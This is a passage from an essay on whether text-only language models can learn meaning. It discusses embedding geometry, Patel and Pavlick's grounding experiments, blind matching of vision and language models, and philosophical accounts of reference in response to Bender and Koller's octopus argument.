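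2. The score depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. January and February score about the same as November and December. If you shift every month along by one, the table of scores barely changes, and this is the symmetry in the title.
3. A word-embedding model gives each word a vector. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is close to the score for those two words. The model therefore needs twelve vectors whose dot products depend only on the gap between the months.
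4. Evenly spaced points on a circle meet this requirement. Put each month 30 degrees after the last on a circle of radius a, and the dot product of two months is a² cos(30° × gap). That is 0.87a² for neighbours, 0 for months three apart and −a² for months six apart. December lands next to January, although nobody told the model that the year starts again.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the best vectors combine several such circles. The largest goes round once a year, and smaller ones that go round more often improve the fit. By the same reasoning, if the score for two places depends on the distance between them, the vectors consist of waves across the map, which a linear probe can add together to approximate latitude and longitude. The proof assumes evenly spaced places and covers only word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues checked that the predicted patterns also appear for real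 US states and in the activations of a small language model from Google.

The months' vectors also form a circle in the right order without data on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues describe this test as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but they actually edited the table of scores, setting every pair of months to chance level and leaving the rest unchanged. The circle remains because the use of thousands of other words varies with the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

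*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof from shifts along a line, circle or grid to symmetries in general. In Bach's chorales, the statistics of major and minor chords barely change when every chord moves up by the same interval, and the resulting vectors form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. For stars, the theory predicts a sphere with finer patterns on top, and Storan and colleagues found those patterns in five of the seven models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich studied.

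Storan and colleagues also got a rough sphere from the word counts of four stargazing guides. They chose these from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word counts tracked positions in the sky, so the result shows that such text exists but not that it is common. They note that many families of words will have no such symmetry, and that applying the theory to language models rests on observation, not proof.

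### Surface statistics or a world model

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a coherent model of whatever produced the data. Marcus accepted that choice and argued for superficial statistics. The work on word counts suggests that a model can learn both. Marcus is right that you don't need a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both turn up in sentences about Texas, but they do so because both cities are in Texas. Word counts reflect the structure of the world because the world influenced what people wrote, and a learner that compresses the counts will recover some of that structure.

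A defender of the octopus argument can say that the map is a by-product of which words occur together, and so belongs to the reflection of meaning that Bender and Koller always granted. Nothing in these experiments shows a model using its map to plan a route. But it is harder to maintain that form carries too little signal to recover standing meanings when counts of word pairs, one of the crudest statistics of form, contain the order of the months. The months are better evidence here than the cities, because a competent speaker may not know the latitude of Paris, but someone who thinks that June comes straight after September doesn't know what "June" means.

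Pair counts alone do not determine the map's orientation. Louwerse and Zwaan point out that their method cannot tell the real United States from one with north and south reversed, and the circle of months would fit the counts equally well backwards. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe got the directions right because they had fitted it to the true coordinates of thousands of places.

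## From matching structure to reference

Suppose a learner has worked out from text that "north", "east", "south" and "west" form a square, with north opposite south, east opposite west, and every other pair adjacent. The learner then comes ashore and finds four real directions related in the same way. There are 24 ways to assign the four words to the four directions, and 8 of them preserve these relations: four rotations and the mirror image of each. If someone points north and says "north", 2 remain, because east and west could still be swapped. If someone then points out east, only the correct assignment remains. Pointing out south instead would have added nothing, because the learner already knew it was opposite north.

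Two demonstrations therefore settle four words, and the structure learned from text does the rest. Michael's octopus learned "lavender" in the same way.

### A few examples in a prompt

Patel and Pavlick (2022, *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*) tried this with GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, all trained only on text. They described simple worlds in text. They wrote each compass direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, which meant "northeast" if it was in the top right corner. They wrote each colour as an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. The colours came from an earlier study by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who asked whether language models encode the structure of colour perception without ever seeing a colour.

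Each prompt paired some of these worlds with the right words, and the model had to name a world whose word was missing from the prompt. The prompt might contain grids for north, east and northeast, and the model would then have to name southwest. For colours, the prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others from one region of the colour space, such as the reds, and the test used colours from elsewhere. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the prompt.

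GPT-3 might have remembered the answers, because many web pages have tables that pair colour names with RGB codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds. For example, the prompt might call the right-hand edge of the grid "north" and the bottom "east", which makes the left-hand edge "south" and the top "west". A model that recalls the usual pairings will get these wrong, while a model that uses the relations between the words should do as well as before. In a third version, they randomly reassigned the words, which destroyed the relations too.

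| GPT-3 on words missing from the prompt | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, first answer correct | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Directions, one of three answers correct | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours, first answer correct | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours, one of three answers correct | 34% | 36% | 13% |

Rotating the world barely changed GPT-3's results, while scrambling it changed them a lot, as we should expect if GPT-3 was using relations it had learned from text. It can't just have been naming directions that the prompt left out, because that would have worked equally well in the scrambled world. The largest GPT-2 model showed little of this pattern, scoring 21%, 20% and 14% on directions when it was allowed three answers.

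The absolute scores are less impressive. Three different directions picked at random would include the right one 37.5% of the time, so 60% is a moderate success. The scoring was also lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". This probably explains why GPT-3 scored as high as 13% on scrambled colours, even though there were 367 to choose from. Patel and Pavlick found lower scores but the same trends when they required an exact match. However, many wrong answers were near misses, such as "wine" for dark red. The average distance between GPT-3's colour and the true one was 96 on the RGB scale, compared with 175 for colour names picked at random.

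A defender of the octopus argument can fairly reply that the worlds in this experiment are themselves strings, so GPT-3 never connected a word to anything outside text. The defender can also fairly reply that the prompt supplied pairs of words and worlds, which Bender and Koller say a form-only learner lacks. The experiment also tested only behaviour, so it doesn't show how GPT-3 represented the directions internally. But it does support the "toe hold" that Bender granted in the conference chat, because it shows that a real model can extend a few pairs to words it has not been shown.

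### Matching words to photos

Bender and Koller's photo thought experiment gives the learner no pairs of text and photos. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argues that a learner might not need them. In a passage quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, he starts from the idea behind the work on word counts, that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together. If photos reflect the same patterns, a model trained on text and a model trained on photos should arrange concepts in similar ways, and someone could connect words to photos by lining up the two arrangements.

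Søgaard and his co-authors tested this in Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* They used fourteen language models from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 families, none of which had trained on images, and fourteen image models. For each concept, they averaged a language model's activations for the word over many Wikipedia sentences, and an image model's activations over many photos. They then looked for the rotation that best carries the photo activations, A, onto the word activations, B:

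Ω = argmin_R ‖RA − B‖, with RᵀR = I

The condition on R lets it rotate or reflect the whole arrangement but not stretch or bend it, so a good fit requires the two arrangements to have nearly the same shape. Li and colleagues fitted R on 70% of the concepts. For each of the rest, they rotated the photo average and checked which of 79,059 words and phrases lay closest to it. In the best case, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64% of concepts, compared with less than 1% for their baselines. It was the nearest word for only about 5% of concepts. Matching was much less accurate for words with several meanings than for words with one.

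The image model that reached 64% was trained on photos with category labels, which might have given it some of the structure of language. But labels cannot explain the score of about 55% reached by an image model that only learned to fill in hidden parts of photos.

Li and colleagues write that if alignment is possible with very few pairs or none, Bender and Koller's "argument fails". They conclude that the photo thought experiment is misleading. This goes further than their evidence, because they fitted the rotation to thousands of pairs. About 300 pairs were enough to beat chance clearly, but every method they tried without pairs failed unless they started it close to the right rotation.

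### Matching with no pairs

A year later, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, found a method that sometimes works without pairs. It uses only distances:

1. Average the image model's activations over all photos in each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, and average the text model's activations over several phrases for each class name.
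2. Measure the distance between every two photo classes, and call it X_ij. Do the same for the names to get Y_ij.
3. Find the assignment π of names to photo classes that makes the two tables of distances agree best:

π* = argmin_π Σ_ij (X_ij − Y_π(i)π(j))²

If cats are close to dogs and far from aeroplanes in both tables, the right assignment will fit better than one that swaps "dog" and "aeroplane". Such tables are irregular, unlike the square of compass directions, so there may be only one good way to match them. For ten classes there are about 3.6 million assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. The results table gives the share of names matched to the right photos in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. Guessing would match 10% correctly.

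| Image model | Trained on | With text model MPNet | With text model RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Photos alone | 69.5% | 100% |
| DeiT | Photos with category labels | 28.5% | 59% |
| CLIP | Photos with captions | 20.5% | 47% |

The perfect score came from pairing an image model trained without any text with a text model that takes only text as input. However, the text models are not pure cases of learning from form in Bender and Koller's sense, because they are sentence encoders. Developers adapt these after the initial training so that related sentences get similar activations, which goes beyond predicting strings. Some of the other language models in the study came from CLIP and were trained with images, so their results are not evidence about learning from form alone.

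The results also depend heavily on which two models one picks, and someone with no known pairs would have no direct way to check which combination had worked. Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. Schnaus and colleagues did match some sets of up to about 40 classes accurately, which shows that the models share part of their structure, but the researchers had used the true pairing to choose classes on which the two models agreed.

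Sorting the photos into classes is also a form of help. Schnaus and colleagues removed it in another test by having a program group the photos by similarity before matching the groups to names. The best combination then labelled 51% of photos correctly. This was the closest any of these studies came to Bender and Koller's test, but the researchers still told the program that there were ten groups and which ten names to use, and they didn't ask it questions about the photos, such as how many dogs were jumping.

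Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, improved the method by replacing similarities with their rank order. Two models may both place cats closer to dogs than to horses but differ in how much closer, and ranks ignore that difference. On a larger photo set, this raised accuracy from 15% to 79%. The test used all 100 classes, so the result does not depend on picking favourable ones. However, the image model was CLIP, which had learned from captions. In a comparison that included DINOv2, Zhao and colleagues report roughly 30% to 60% for 100 classes, still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

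Bender and Koller were willing to say that accurate translation does not require understanding. They would find it harder to say the same about the photo test, because they designed it to isolate the learning of meaning. Their paper predates all these experiments, so we can't tell from it how they would judge a partial success.

### How far the match goes

Blind matching works only to the extent that text and image models arrange things alike. In their "Platonic representation hypothesis", Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that models trained on different kinds of data converge on one shared representation of reality as they improve. Several papers in 2026 examined the evidence for this, and their results are more complicated than the hypothesis suggests.

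The main measure uses photos and their captions. For each photo, researchers find its 10 nearest neighbours among the other photos and count how many of those neighbours' captions are also among the 10 nearest neighbours of the photo's own caption. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found an overlap of 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 pairs, where chance is about 1%. In a collection of 15 million, the overlap was 0.8%. Two image models, or two language models, still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections.

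This is because in a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be whatever other car is there. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, whatever its size, agreement stayed steady. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the details differently. More detailed captions narrowed the gap, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

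*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion. After correction for network size, most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods were large enough to count as broad categories.

The two sides also disagree about whether better language models match image models more closely. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levels off for recent models when they measure ability by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it continues if the captions are accurate and informative. With such captions, a language model's score on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.66 with its agreement with an image model. But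 the best pairs of language and image models shared only a little over 30% of neighbours, compared with around 50% for pairs of the same kind of model.

So the structure that text and photos share is probably enough to tell dogs from aeroplanes, but not one breed of terrier from another. To answer Bender and Koller's question about jumping dogs, a learner would have to match not only categories but also verbs, numbers and the way they combine. Li and colleagues had some success with verbs, but none of these studies matched whole sentences to scenes.

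### What a match leaves open

In all of the photo studies, a researcher computes the match, and the language model neither uses it nor is changed by it. This matters for whether the language model itself understands "dog", but much less for Bender and Koller's claim that form carries too little signal, because a learner could also find a match that a researcher can find by comparing two tables of distances. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes how the octopus might do this. Given a camera, it could build its own arrangement of images and try different ways of matching it to the islanders' words until one fitted.

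A good fit is still not the same as reference. The four seasons form the same square as the compass directions, with winter opposite summer and spring opposite autumn. A learner that knew only the square could match "north", "east", "south" and "west" to the seasons as well as to the directions. Accidental fits become rarer with more words, but something besides the fit has to make "north" a word for a direction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that without a criterion for what fixes the content of a representation, we risk mistaking a chance correlation for a representation.

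History is one candidate for what fixes reference. Text about directions has its patterns because people who dealt with real directions wrote it, and the seasons had no such role in producing the word "north". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* proposes that representations are about the things that were involved, in the right way, in producing them. On this account, even a model trained only on text could produce words that refer. The paper only sketches the account, though, and much depends on what "in the right way" means.

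*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) also looks to causes and history. It starts with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Modern networks compute with vectors instead of symbols, but they face the same problem of what could make a vector be about anything, apart from our reading of it.

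Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people call grounding and argue that the one at issue here is reference. They hold that some language models have the causal and historical links that reference requires, particularly models that developers have adjusted with human ratings. On their view, neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for this. They add that a model with grounded internal states might still not understand anything.

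This challenges Bender and Koller's argument less than it seems to, because the argument never covered models adjusted with human ratings. It is a greater challenge to the conclusion many people draw from the argument, that a machine needs eyes or a body to mean anything.

Other philosophers think meaning doesn't require reference. They hold that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, that is, its connections to other words and the inferences it supports. On this view, knowing what "north" means is largely knowing that it is opposite south, and that someone who walks north and then turns right is walking east. Li and colleagues list Piantadosi and Hill (2022) among those who credit language models with this kind of meaning but not with reference. If this view is right, a text-only model could have learned meanings before anyone matched its words to anything. Bender and Koller rule this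 out by defining meaning as a relation to something outside language, so the disagreement is about the definition of meaning, which experiments with photos can't settle.

None of this work tests the claim about communicative intent. The experiments match words to directions, colours and classes of photos, and none of them includes a speaker who is trying to communicate something. One of Bender and Koller's own photo questions would have come closer. Kim sees a picture and says "What a cute dog", and the system has to find what is cute. If the picture shows three dogs, the system has to know what dogs look like and also work out which one Kim means.
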